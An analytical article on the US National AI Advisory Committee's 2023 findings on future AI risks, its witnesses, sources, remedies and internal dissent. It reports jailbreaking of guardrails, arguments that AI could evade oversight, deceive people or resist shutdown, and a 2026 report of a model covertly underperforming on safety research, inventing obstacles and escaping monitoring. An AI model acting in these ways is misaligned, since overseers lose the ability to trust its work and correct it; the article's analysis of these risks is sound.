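# The US National AI Advisory Committee's 2023 Findings on the Potential Future Risks of AI

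## The committee and its four findings

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President on artificial intelligence (AI). NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), or the Findings for short, named harms that more advanced AI might bring and listed remedies that experts had proposed.

Congress provided for the committee in section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. Under that section, codified as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the Secretary of Commerce appoints members to advise the President and the White House's National AI Initiative Office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, administers the committee. The members' advice is not binding, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence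 Advisory Committee Charter* limits the committee to functioning "solely as an advisory body".

The statute gives the committee thirteen topics. One is the state of AI science, including progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) defines as a system that can match or outperform people at an extremely wide range of tasks. The term AGI does not appear in the Findings.

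The first 27 members joined the committee in April 2022. Based on the affiliations listed in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, twelve came from companies, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the AI developer Anthropic, and seven from universities. The others included the head of the AFL-CIO labor federation's technology institute and leaders of civil society groups such as Data & Society. One member had resigned by May 2023, when the committee delivered its *Year 1 Report* (2023).

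NIST's archive list, *NAIAC* (2025), places the Findings under "non-decisional documents", separate from the committee's recommendations. A recommendation is a request for specific government action. For example, in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), also from October 2023, the committee asked for an AI rapid response team sponsored by several agencies. The Findings contain no request to any named agency.

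### From hearing to publication

The Findings came from the AI Futures working group, one of nine that the committee announced in June 2023. On August 3, 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke at an online session that NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists as "Harnessing AI for the Benefit of Humanity". The committee calls this a public hearing, but NIST's official notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), announced an "open briefing session", which the public could watch but not address.

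The full committee met on October 19 at the Commerce Department. A second notice under the same title, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), lists reporting the working groups' findings as one purpose of the meeting. The findings document is dated October 2023, but its address on ai.gov, the government site that hosted the committee's work, includes a folder for November 2023, so it probably went online shortly after the meeting.

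The working group's membership at the time is uncertain. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, the June 2023 announcement, names the groups but not their members. An archived page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University and Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the software company DataRobot as chairs, and Jack Clark, David Danks, Ashley Llorens and Swami Sivasubramanian as members. But that page dates from about January 2025, when the committee had five working groups instead of nine and this one had a different subtitle. All six people sat on the committee throughout 2023, and some or all of them may have held the hearing, but the roster does not establish this.

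### Misuse, side effects and evaded safeguards

NAIAC begins by acknowledging that AI risks can be sorted in various ways, and it presents its own categories as only some of the prominent ones. These categories overlap a good deal, and misinformation, for instance, appears in each of the first three findings.

Finding 1 concerns how AI causes harm. The committee describes some AI tools as having no clear objective and gives the example of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on the narrow task of predicting text, but that training does not determine what people will use it for. The same model can write marketing copy, translate, or produce misinformation in bulk, so the harm depends on what the user wants from it.

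Other systems have a definite objective and do damage in reaching it. The committee's example is a system that aims for more clicks and unintentionally contributes to the polarization of society (presumably because divisive material attracts clicks). The system does what its designers asked, so the harm comes from the objective they chose rather than from a bad actor who could be stopped. The committee labels this category "unintended circumstances" in the heading of Finding 1, but the text below makes clear that it means unintended consequences.

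The committee writes that open-source models, which outsiders can obtain and adapt, widen access to AI development but also give criminals a tool for phishing and scams. It says closed models, which stay under their developer's control, pose similar risks in the wrong hands, and it does not favor either type on the question of misuse.

The remaining category, circumvention of safety measures, covers two different problems. The first is people getting past the guardrails that developers build into foundation models to prevent harmful uses. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that can serve many tasks. The committee sees "substantial evidence" that malicious people can get past these guardrails, and it calls for continued research on the problem. They typically do so by wording a request so that the model breaks its own rules, which is called jailbreaking.

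Under the same heading as jailbreaking, the committee writes that as AI systems become more sophisticated, they may themselves find ways around the protocols that people set up to oversee or limit them. An AI might interpret a safety measure differently from its designers, or find a loophole. The committee calls this a heightened risk but describes no case of it, so the "substantial evidence" about jailbreaking does not extend to AI systems escaping oversight on their own.

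### Jobs, inequality and trust

In Finding 2, the committee predicts that AI will disrupt employment but leaves open whether the effects will be good or bad. AI could improve jobs and open them to more people, or it could increase inequality, both through its effects on sectors that rely on routine tasks and through the rise of companies built around AI.

The committee is careful in interpreting the studies it refers to, which measure exposure, or roughly how much AI could affect the tasks in a job. A highly exposed job need not disappear, because the market for what the worker produces could expand, and AI might also improve the performance of weaker workers. The committee does assert that some jobs will disappear and others will be created, but it does not estimate how many.

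The committee warns that inequality could rise starkly, even as productivity grows, if the government and others do not develop the ability to detect disruption early and if workers lack knowledge of labor market trends, retraining programs and support such as wage insurance. Wage insurance generally pays displaced workers who move to lower-paid jobs part of the difference in wages. Finding 4, which contains the remedies, does not mention it.

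The rest of Finding 2 briefly mentions individual privacy, copyright infringement and people's increasing dependence on AI. It explains how only one social harm would come about. People have difficulty verifying whether content is authentic, which makes deepfakes (convincing synthetic images, audio or video) and misinformation more worrying, and these could undermine democratic processes.

### Catastrophic risks

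With Finding 3 the committee turns to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, though it sets no threshold in deaths or damage that would separate a catastrophe from an ordinary harm. It lists four:

- **Uncontrolled growth.** Some people have raised the concern that more sophisticated AI could act unpredictably and take decisions that its own developers do not fully understand. Despite the label, the entry describes poor understanding and not growth. It has nothing about systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or improve their own abilities.
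- **Destabilization of democracy.** Malicious use of AI to meddle in elections could weaken confidence in them. The committee has in mind the spread of false information and also more direct manipulation of how people vote.
- **National security threats.** Malicious inputs can trick AI systems into operational failures. AI in warfare, cyberattacks and bioweapons could intensify conflicts and bring unpredictable tactics. The committee does not explain how AI would help anyone make a biological weapon.
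- **Manipulation and polarization.** AI on social media platforms can manipulate information to keep users engaged, with polarization and misinformation as side effects.

The committee notes that experts disagree on whether superhuman AI is feasible and whether these four risks should be called catastrophic. It adds that many of them are malicious uses, unintended consequences, or economic and social harms from the earlier findings, "taken to their extreme".

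The committee does not go through the cases, but they are easy to match to familiar harms. Manipulation and polarization is the harm from Finding 1's click-maximizing system at the scale of a whole society. Destabilization of democracy involves using the bulk misinformation of Finding 1 and the deepfakes of Finding 2 to target an election. An attacker who uses AI for a bioweapon or a cyberattack has a malicious objective, as does one who uses it for phishing, but the results are far worse. If the claim is right, most catastrophes would be larger versions of familiar harms, and work to prevent ordinary misuse and side effects would also help prevent the extreme cases.

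The idea that extreme risks are larger versions of the earlier ones fits "uncontrolled growth" least well, because an AI that its developers do not understand and cannot restrain is a different kind of problem from a scam or a job loss. The most similar risk in the earlier findings is an AI system that finds a way around its overseers. But circumvention of safety measures is the one category from Finding 1 that the committee leaves out when it names the risks that could be taken to extremes. The committee wrote that this could happen with "many of these risks" and did not identify the exceptions.

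The *Year-Two Insights Report*, a later NAIAC document, summarizes the Findings. The summary gives a single example of catastrophic risk, the destabilization of democracy, and describes the dangers in general as arising "if the technology is misused". It does not mention that the committee had also considered AI acting unpredictably without a malicious user.

### The remedies

Finding 4 consists of eight entries that the committee introduces as strategies "suggested by the experts". Within the entries, the committee sometimes reports a suggestion, often without identifying who made it, and sometimes states directly that something is imperative or that companies should do it. The table groups the entries by subject and separates them by this difference in wording.

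| Subject | In the committee's own voice | Reported as a suggestion by others |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rules need flexibility and input from companies, advocacy groups and academics | Attach risk to AI's uses, not to the technology; make some voluntary commitments obligatory; possibly outside verification, registration and licensing of certain systems |
| Research | Investment is "paramount"; the country needs both open and classified work | Divide research into public and classified parts; build collaborations among institutes worldwide |
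| International coordination | Work with other nations, including some beyond the traditional US allies, to prevent misuse of powerful tools | None |
| Company governance | Companies should invest in AI governance and adopt internal ethics rules, with human oversight | Include AI builders, users and civil society |
| Public education | Teach people what AI tools can and cannot do; retrain workers | None |
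| Safety rules | Products for high-risk uses should meet safety standards before launch; the hardware must be secure | Ban systems designed to harm humans; require "kill switches" for rogue AIs; take tools that break the rules off the market |

The middle column is tentative because the committee placed all eight entries under a heading that credits experts. A phrase such as "it's imperative" may express the committee's own conviction or paraphrase a witness. The wording on research is similarly loose. In one entry, the committee reports the division into public and classified research as something others had suggested. In the next, titled "Research with humanity at its core", it says in its own voice that both kinds are needed.

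The committee gives its weakest endorsement to the strongest forms of regulation, which are licensing, registration and third-party verification. Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before building or releasing a system. Registration would at least tell the authorities that the system exists, and third-party verification would have an outsider check it. The committee mentions all three in one sentence, as "other possible suggestions", and does not say which systems they would cover. They also fit poorly with the advice to attach risk to uses. If a foundation model can be used for translation or for fraud, a regulator who looks only at uses would have little reason to license the model itself, while one who fears what the model could do in anyone's hands would want to license it before any use begins. The committee lists both approaches without choosing between them.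 It is a little more definite about the voluntary commitments to responsible development that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, suggesting that some of them become obligations.

The committee describes public research as ordinary, openly published academic work on technical safety and on governance and regulation to protect the public. Classified research would cover countermeasures against malicious users and against accidental loss of control over AI where national security is at stake. The committee does not explain the secrecy, but publishing a countermeasure would presumably help the people it is meant to stop.

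In Finding 1, the committee worried that an AI might find loopholes in the measures meant to limit it. That concern applies to kill switches, which let people shut a system down. Finding 4 does not address how a switch would work on a system capable of evading it, or who would have the authority to use it.

Outside the eight entries, the committee calls it essential that users know when they are dealing with an AI. In the "Context" part that follows the findings, it says that risk management frameworks such as NIST's could reduce some of the risks. Because foundation models have become harder to explain, it also wants investment in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, or in careful tests of whether a model is reliable. It also suggests that developers could build in slower, more deliberate reasoning, which it calls "system two" reasoning, a term from psychology.

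### Near-term and long-term risks

The "Context" part classifies risks by time as well as by type of harm. Near-term risks include algorithmic bias and discrimination, especially against marginalized groups, misuse of AI in surveillance, invasions of privacy, and job losses in certain sectors. The committee states that near-term risks have already appeared in society. It writes more tentatively that long-term risks "could encompass" a growing concentration of power and control, autonomous weapons that change warfare without proper oversight, and superintelligent AI that acts in ways misaligned with human values.

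This division does not match the four findings. Bias is listed first among the near-term risks, but no finding is devoted to it, and it gets only a phrase in the document's introduction. Election interference, a catastrophic risk in Finding 3, is on neither list. Catastrophic risks can also be near-term. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement*, expected misuse to directly threaten the democratic process and national security within one to three years.

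The committee mentions superintelligent AI with values at odds with human ones in part of one sentence, and the word "superintelligent" appears nowhere else in the document. This is the risk furthest from any of the committee's examples. The closest parallels in the numbered findings are the AI system that evades its overseers in Finding 1, the unpredictable system in Finding 3 and the "rogue AIs" for which experts wanted kill switches.

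## The testimony and sources behind the findings

NAIAC supports the Findings with 17 footnotes, and the sources vary widely in quality. Seven footnotes cite news stories or other articles for general readers, and only two cite research papers on what AI can do. The committee cites the August 3 session and the witnesses' own writings only in the footnotes to the remedies and the "Context" part. It used other sources for the risks in the first three findings, even where a witness had just given the Senate a fuller account.

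### The witnesses

Yoshua Bengio gave the committee a short written statement for the session. He expected misuse of AI to threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. He also wrote that people could lose control of AI, with existential risk (the possibility of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss), "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". The period for the first forecast ended in August 2026, and the earliest date for the second is August 2028.

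Bengio wanted the government to start by talking to China, as the "immediate and primary action". The two countries would agree on principles for monitoring AI, and each would promise not to use powerful AI to attack the other or destabilize its government or economy. He expected this to make it easier to bring in the G7 and then other countries, including those without advanced AI of their own, since computer and biological viruses cross borders.

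Bengio referred the committee to the reasons he had given a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about a week earlier. In his *Written Testimony* to the subcommittee, Bengio (2023) compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so a company can comply with a contract's wording and still defeat its purpose. An AI could exploit gaps in its goal in the same way. It might also resist shutdown without being designed to, because it cannot achieve its goal while switched off.

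Stuart Russell made a similar argument at the same hearing. In his *Written Testimony*, he explained that social media systems that maximize clicks learn to manipulate their users, and that a more intelligent system could deceive people or preempt their interference in pursuit of its objective. He considered large language models worse in one respect. Because they learn by imitating human writing, they may pick up human goals such as persuasion, and their developers have no way to find out which ones.

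Bengio and Russell disagreed somewhat about timing. Bengio saw a "significant probability" that superhuman AI was only a few years away. Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce human-level AI. He thought it would take several conceptual breakthroughs, and that their timing was very hard to predict.

Francesca Rossi's influence is harder to identify. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists a written comment from Rossi for August 3 alongside Bengio's, but the only work of Rossi's that the committee cites is *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which it uses to support involving many kinds of people in AI governance. Rossi may also be the source of the suggestion to attach risk to AI's uses and not to the technology. Neither Bengio nor Russell argued for this in their testimony, and IBM, Rossi's employer, had publicly promoted it. However, IBM's chief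 privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, was a member of NAIAC, so the idea could have come from inside the committee.

Testimony like this can explain how a harm might happen, and it shows that leading researchers take the harm seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the harm is, especially for systems that did not exist in 2023. The three speakers were also not a representative sample of AI researchers. Bengio and Russell had both signed a May 2023 public statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

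### From testimony to remedies

Many of the remedies in Finding 4 resemble proposals by Bengio or Russell, but the committee's versions are usually weaker or less specific.

| Subject | What the witnesses proposed | What the committee wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | Russell: a "prerequisite for effective regulation". Bengio: licenses for access to highly capable systems, and registration above a set amount of training computation | Possible suggestions for "certain AI systems" |
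| Dangerous capabilities | Bengio: restrict or prohibit such systems, using criminal law | No equivalent |
| Regulator | Russell: a new federal agency that can make rules | No equivalent |
| International agreement | Bengio: talks with China first. Bengio: a worldwide treaty and a UN agency | Work with nations "beyond the traditional U.S. allies" |
| Classified research | Bengio: a network of independent, non-profit laboratories across several democracies | Classified research, with no institution specified |
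| Safety before launch | Russell: basic requirements for all AI systems | Safety standards for high-risk uses |
| Hardware | Russell: computers that refuse to run software unless it is known to be safe | Hardware should be secure |

The committee kept the general direction of these proposals but left out most of the institutions, thresholds and countries. Because the document made no recommendations, the committee could have reported a witness's calls for a new agency and talks with China without endorsing them, as it did with licensing.

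The committee also left out Bengio's dates. It lists superintelligent AI at odds with human values as a long-term risk, but does not mention that Bengio, one of the three speakers, thought people might lose control of AI by 2028.

The entry on kill switches is the clearest case of a proposal with the wrong source. The committee's footnote cites a July 2023 White House document on the companies' voluntary commitments, but the entry closely follows Russell's Senate testimony, and he may have repeated those points on August 3. The committee cites that testimony only for international coordination, where the wording is closer to Bengio's statement.

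Russell called the kill switch a "termination obligation" and took it from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. A company would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down its system and any copies, and use it when the company detected certain conditions, such as the system copying itself. The committee, by contrast, did not specify who must act or when. Russell did not explain how to make the mechanism work on a system that resists shutdown, the problem Bengio had raised.

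The committee's rule that tools must leave the market if they "flout rules" is similarly vague. Russell wanted immediate withdrawal, and possibly fines, for specific behavior, including breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real people. Strictly applied, Russell's rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market in 2023, because it had already invented a sexual harassment case against a law professor. The committee's version has no such consequence because it does not specify which rules it means.

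Russell also reported that many AI researchers wanted a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. The committee writes of prohibiting systems "designed to harm humans", which would make the rule depend on the designer's purpose. The ban Russell described would cover any machine that makes the decision to kill, including civilian products such as a security camera fitted with a weapon.

### Studies of jobs and phishing

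The main source for the committee's discussion of employment is *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues. They had people and the AI model GPT-4 rate the tasks listed for each occupation in a US government database. A task counted as exposed if a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

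These ratings describe what the technology could do. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how quickly employers would adopt it or whether they would then hire fewer people, so the committee was right to warn that exposure does not mean job loss. But the study fits poorly with the committee's emphasis on sectors that rely on routine tasks, because higher-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. Russell had also told the Senate that the threat had moved from trucking and low-skilled clerical work to lawyers, writers and artists.

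Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This does not prove that AI caused the gap, but it is consistent with the committee's expectation of disruption, with the effect concentrated among people starting their careers.

The committee cites *How well does GPT phish people?* (Sharma et al., 2023) on phishing. The experiment examined phishing emails written by a GPT model and the cognitive biases they exploit. The citation follows a sentence about criminals using open-source models, but OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and its successors closed. The study is therefore better evidence for the committee's next sentence, which says that closed models carry similar risks. An experiment can test whether people fall for such emails, but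 it cannot measure how often criminals send them.

By late 2026 there was evidence of large-scale criminal use of AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models, which supports the committee's view that both open and closed models can be misused. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. This is less severe than the intensified conflict and unpredictable tactics the committee warned of.

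### A poll and press reports

Alongside the study of job exposure, the committee cites a Gallup poll, Lydia Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023). In August 2023, 22% of US workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up from 15% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came from workers with college degrees. The poll measured workers' worry, but they may be wrong about their prospects. It also did not measure inequality, which is the subject of the sentence that cites it. The committee then writes that "these studies discuss exposure to AI", which is true of the study by Eloundou and colleagues but not of the Gallup poll.

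The footnote that cites Eloundou and colleagues also contains a misplaced link to a paper unrelated to jobs, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023). The paper showed that people could defeat the safety training of several leading chatbots, and it is the strongest evidence in the document for Finding 1's claim that malicious people can get past guardrails. In Finding 1 itself, the committee supports the phrase "substantial evidence" with only a CNBC story, Rohan Goswami's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules, or die* (2023).

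Later testing supports the claim. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although the best-protected systems took much more expert effort.

The committee's other claim about safeguards, that AI systems may find ways around them, has a weaker source. The footnote cites Cade Metz's *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023), a New York Times story about people defeating the controls. It gives no evidence that an AI would do so on its own initiative. The committee's wording, that an AI might interpret a safety measure differently or "identify loopholes", is much closer to Bengio's comparison with contracts. That comparison would have been a more suitable citation, though it is an argument about what could happen, not an observed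 case.

Developers have since observed behavior closer to what the committee feared. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as research on making AI more capable. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior.

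The model withheld effort in a way that its overseers mostly failed to detect, which is evidence for a claim that had almost none in 2023. But this is not a case of an AI escaping human control. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

The first of the committee's catastrophic risks, "uncontrolled growth", has the weakest source of all. The claim is that AI could act unpredictably and in ways its developers do not fully understand, but the footnote cites Kathy Haan's *24 Top AI Statistics And Trends In 2023*, a list on the consumer finance site Forbes Advisor. The link points to a forecast that the AI market will grow by about 37% a year. Market growth has no bearing on whether developers understand their systems, but it may explain why the entry's label does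 not match its text.

The claim is more credible than its footnote. Russell had explained to the Senate that researchers can inspect every part of a large neural network and still find its workings largely impossible to understand. The OpenAI case suggests this remains a problem, since the company saw the gap in Astra's performance grow during training but did not find the exact cause.

The committee cites no research paper for the other three catastrophic risks either. For national security threats, including bioweapons, it cites Joseph Clarke's *AI Security Center to Open at National Security Agency* (2023), a Defense Department news story. The new office shows that the government was concerned, but it is not evidence that AI helps anyone build a weapon. Russell had given the Senate more specific evidence, an experiment in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students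 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology within an hour. Even that experiment tested only what information the chatbots would give, not whether the students could have used it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the fear that the chatbots of 2023 could turn beginners into capable biologists. The result is less informative about people who already have training, or about the considerably stronger models of late 2026.

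The committee relies on Dan Morrison's *The Good, the Bad and the Algorithmic* (2023) for the danger to elections. It is a post on a discussion site run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues later provided better evidence on persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with AI models. The models changed people's opinions, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments measured opinions straight after a conversation that people had agreed to have, so the effect on votes in a real campaign could be much smaller.

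For the last risk, polarization through social media, the committee cites Andrew Myers's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023), a Stanford University article about political messages written by AI, but the committee's claim is about systems that choose which posts people see. Russell did address such systems, but he said the evidence came from theoretical analysis and simulations, and complained that researchers could not run large experiments without the platforms' cooperation.

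Piccardi and colleagues (2025) got around that obstacle in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users of the social network X during the 2024 US election campaign. Over ten days, increasing or decreasing the hostile partisan content people saw changed their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So the order of posts can affect polarization, as the committee assumed. The experiment did not test whether X's own ranking system had made its users more polarized.

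## Caveats, the statement on existential risk and the record of dissent

The thin sourcing for the catastrophic risks matters less because NAIAC claimed little about them. The committee hedged the Findings in three places. In Finding 2 it cautioned that exposure to AI does not necessarily lead to job loss, and in Finding 3 it noted that experts disagree about whether superhuman AI is feasible and whether the risks count as catastrophic. The broadest hedge is in the "Context" part, where the committee writes that experts also differ on the types of risk, the timing of the longer-term ones, their likelihood, and whether they are existential. The word "existential" appears nowhere else in the document, and "extinction" never appears.

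These disagreements affect different claims. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible has good reason to dismiss the worry about superintelligent AI with values at odds with ours. But election interference, cyberattacks and bioweapons require only a capable tool and a malicious person, so doubts about superhuman AI give little reason to dismiss those risks. The dispute over the word "catastrophic" is partly about definitions, because the committee set no threshold for a catastrophe. Disagreement about likelihood matters most because it applies to every risk in the document, and the committee does not give even rough probabilities.

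It also does not say who disagrees, or in which direction. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper on the most advanced systems, at least acknowledges that some experts think some of the risks are overstated. The doubts about feasibility probably did not come from Bengio or Russell, who both treated superhuman AI as achievable but disagreed about when it would arrive.

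The committee adds that long-term risks are more uncertain "by definition", because they are not present in society today. They usually are more uncertain, but not by definition. Uncertainty depends on the evidence, and a harm that has already begun can be hard to measure. For example, the committee lists job losses as a near-term risk, but researchers still cannot say with confidence how many jobs AI has eliminated.

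The committee treats this disagreement as a reason to act early and stresses the need for "proactive measures". That is defensible, because some precautions are useless once the harm has happened. But without a probability, readers cannot tell how much precaution is warranted. A one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI would justify licensing and much more, while a one-in-a-million chance might justify little beyond research.

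The remaining firm claims are modest: near-term risks have already appeared, malicious people can get past guardrails, and AI will eliminate some jobs and create others. On catastrophic risk, the committee describes what could happen or what worries people have raised. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in three could both accept the Findings as written.

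### The statement on existential risk

NAIAC issued a separate two-sentence *Statement* (2023) on AI and existential risk that month. The committee says that arguments about existential risk should not "detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities". It gives no reasons or examples.

Both sentences are about how certain arguments affect other work, not how likely human extinction is. Bengio, who thought people might lose control of AI within five years, could have signed the Statement, and so could someone who considers the idea science fiction. In a later summary of its work, NAIAC described the Statement as a warning about "focus on existential risks", which makes it clearer that the Statement is about where attention goes.

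The Statement ranks AI risks incompletely. It guarantees existing risks and opportunities a place on the agenda but gives existential risk no such guarantee. The committee did not also warn against letting work on existing harms crowd out preparation for extreme ones. It also left out risks that are neither existing nor existential, such as autonomous weapons and the concentration of power. Both are on the committee's long-term list, so by its own account they are not existing risks, and they need not threaten human survival.

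There is a good case for a reminder of this kind. Officials have limited time, and harms such as discrimination by algorithms already have victims. The evidence for those harms is also better, and Bengio himself had described bias and discrimination to the committee as "better researched and established" risks. An agency can change a biased hiring system and check whether the change worked, which it cannot do with a measure against extinction. Existential risk can also dominate a discussion, because even a tiny probability, multiplied by the number of people alive, produces an enormous expected loss, and someone who reasoned this way consistently might never address anything else.

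The first objection to the Statement is the lack of evidence that anyone was neglecting existing harms. The two witnesses most worried about extinction, Russell and Bengio, were already doing what the Statement asks. Russell warned the Senate that AGI could lead to human extinction, but in the same summary he asked for regulation that could adapt to growing risks "while responding to present harms". Bengio opened his statement to NAIAC with the economic and social benefits of AI.

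A risk is also no less urgent because it has not yet arrived. People can correct a discriminatory algorithm after discovering the harm it has done, but extinction is irreversible. Precautions against it therefore have to come beforehand, when there are no victims to press for them.

The Statement is hard to object to as a warning against too narrow a focus. It is much less useful for setting priorities, because the committee does not say how much attention existential risk should get. An official could cite it to justify ignoring existential risk as easily as to justify working on it alongside other risks.

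### Ordinary AI systems

The committee's concern with ordinary AI is clearer in NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023) on "Generative AI Away from the Frontier", also from October. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and "frontier" systems are the most advanced of their time. The committee thought government and industry had focused on the frontier and paid too little attention to the older or smaller systems that many more people can obtain. For example, the voluntary commitments of July 2023 applied only to generative models more powerful than the existing frontier.

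The committee saw three kinds of risk in the more ordinary systems. People could use them to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons, or private information, such as someone's home address. The systems could also produce harmful content very quickly, either because a user wanted it or through their own errors. The committee stressed that the scale of these risks was "largely unknown". Companies had tested their own systems but mostly kept the results private.

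Open-source systems posed a further problem because anyone can modify one and remove its guardrails, so a test of the original release may reveal little about the versions people use. The people with the most experience of such testing worked at AI companies, where legal and technical obstacles made it hard to work with open-source systems. Universities and civil society groups could work with them more easily but often lacked the experience. Open-source software has historically been easier for outsiders to understand than proprietary software, but the committee thought generative AI might be an exception, citing an August 3 briefing by the computer scientist Percy Liang.

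Unlike the Findings, this document contains requests. The committee asked the administration to encourage companies to extend their voluntary commitments to weaker models, depending on the risk. It asked NIST to work with outside groups on ways to test the openly available ones.

The committee also says, in a parenthesis, that it takes no position on how likely an AI system is to threaten humanity on its own, rather than by helping people do so. This is more explicit than anything in the Findings or the Statement and suggests the committee avoided the question deliberately. The chemical weapons example shows how hard it is to separate existing risks from extreme ones, since a widely available model could in principle contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

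### Votes and minutes

Neither the Findings nor the Statement contains a vote count or a named dissent. The archived NAIAC page lists the October 19, 2023 meeting without minutes, and NIST asks people to request minutes by email. The October minutes may well exist, because the same page also lacks a link to the February 22, 2024 minutes, which are public.

NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for that February meeting show how members handled disagreement four months later. They voted by roll call on four documents from the committee's law enforcement subcommittee, and nobody voted against any of them. Of the 68 votes cast, 60 were to "approve with edits" and eight were to approve outright. Two members recused themselves from one vote each.

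Some edits changed the substance. One draft called for "external review" when a law enforcement agency claimed an exemption from reporting its use of AI. Members replaced the phrase with "oversight" to make clear that the reviewers would be government officials.

If the committee worked the same way in October, members could have settled disagreements by changing the wording, leaving no sign in the published text. Some of the hedges in the Findings may have originated this way, though no available record confirms it. The "non-decisional" label on the Findings does not show whether the committee voted on them, because the subcommittee's roadmap has the same label and the full committee voted on it. The absence of a named dissent is therefore not evidence that the members were unanimous.

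The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had already accused NAIAC of breaking federal transparency law by publishing only an agenda for its February 2023 meeting.

The February 2024 minutes record a difference of emphasis that bears on the Statement. Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS wanted the working groups to imagine a society that benefits from AI, not just one that stays safe from it. David Danks agreed that this was part of the committee's job. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of Vera, argued that the priority given to safety should depend on the risk of the particular system, and asked members to consider both benefits and safety.

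The committee had described the Findings as the first in a series on the opportunities and risks of AI, but by February the AI Futures working group had shifted toward the benefits and planned to work on scientific discovery, the development of AI and its hardware, and economic growth. The full committee returned to safety in May 2024 with NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024).

### Civil rights and extreme capabilities

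Some members had disagreed openly with the committee's approach in its first-year report, five months before the Findings. Data & Society's *Member Perspective* reproduces their joint submission, which they wrote as individuals. Janet Haven, who ran Data & Society and sat on the committee, probably signed it.

The signers welcomed many of the report's recommendations but thought the committee's work lacked a foundation. They wanted that foundation to be civil and human rights, following the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, and considered the report's reference to the *Blueprint* insufficient. They reasoned that policy needs stable values because AI changes quickly. They also argued that a few companies had amassed so much money, data, computing power and talent that the government should put people's rights ahead of corporate concerns.

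The signers wanted legislation, beginning with a comprehensive privacy law. They also wanted audits in which the public takes part, and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. They asked the committee to look at the algorithms that employers use to hire, monitor and fire low-paid workers, and at AI in housing, health care and public benefits, but did not mention existential risk.

They had some success with their procedural requests. They wanted the law enforcement subcommittee to start work, and NAIAC welcomed its new members at a public meeting in October 2023. They also asked for more public engagement, and the committee went from meeting every few months to about once a month.

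The Findings did much less for the signers' larger aims. None of the eight entries in Finding 4 mentions a privacy law or redress for people harmed by AI, although a separate October recommendation covered applying NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a way that respects rights. The signers had also written that the public deserved to see where members differed, but in the Findings the committee attributes differences of opinion to unnamed experts and never to its own members.

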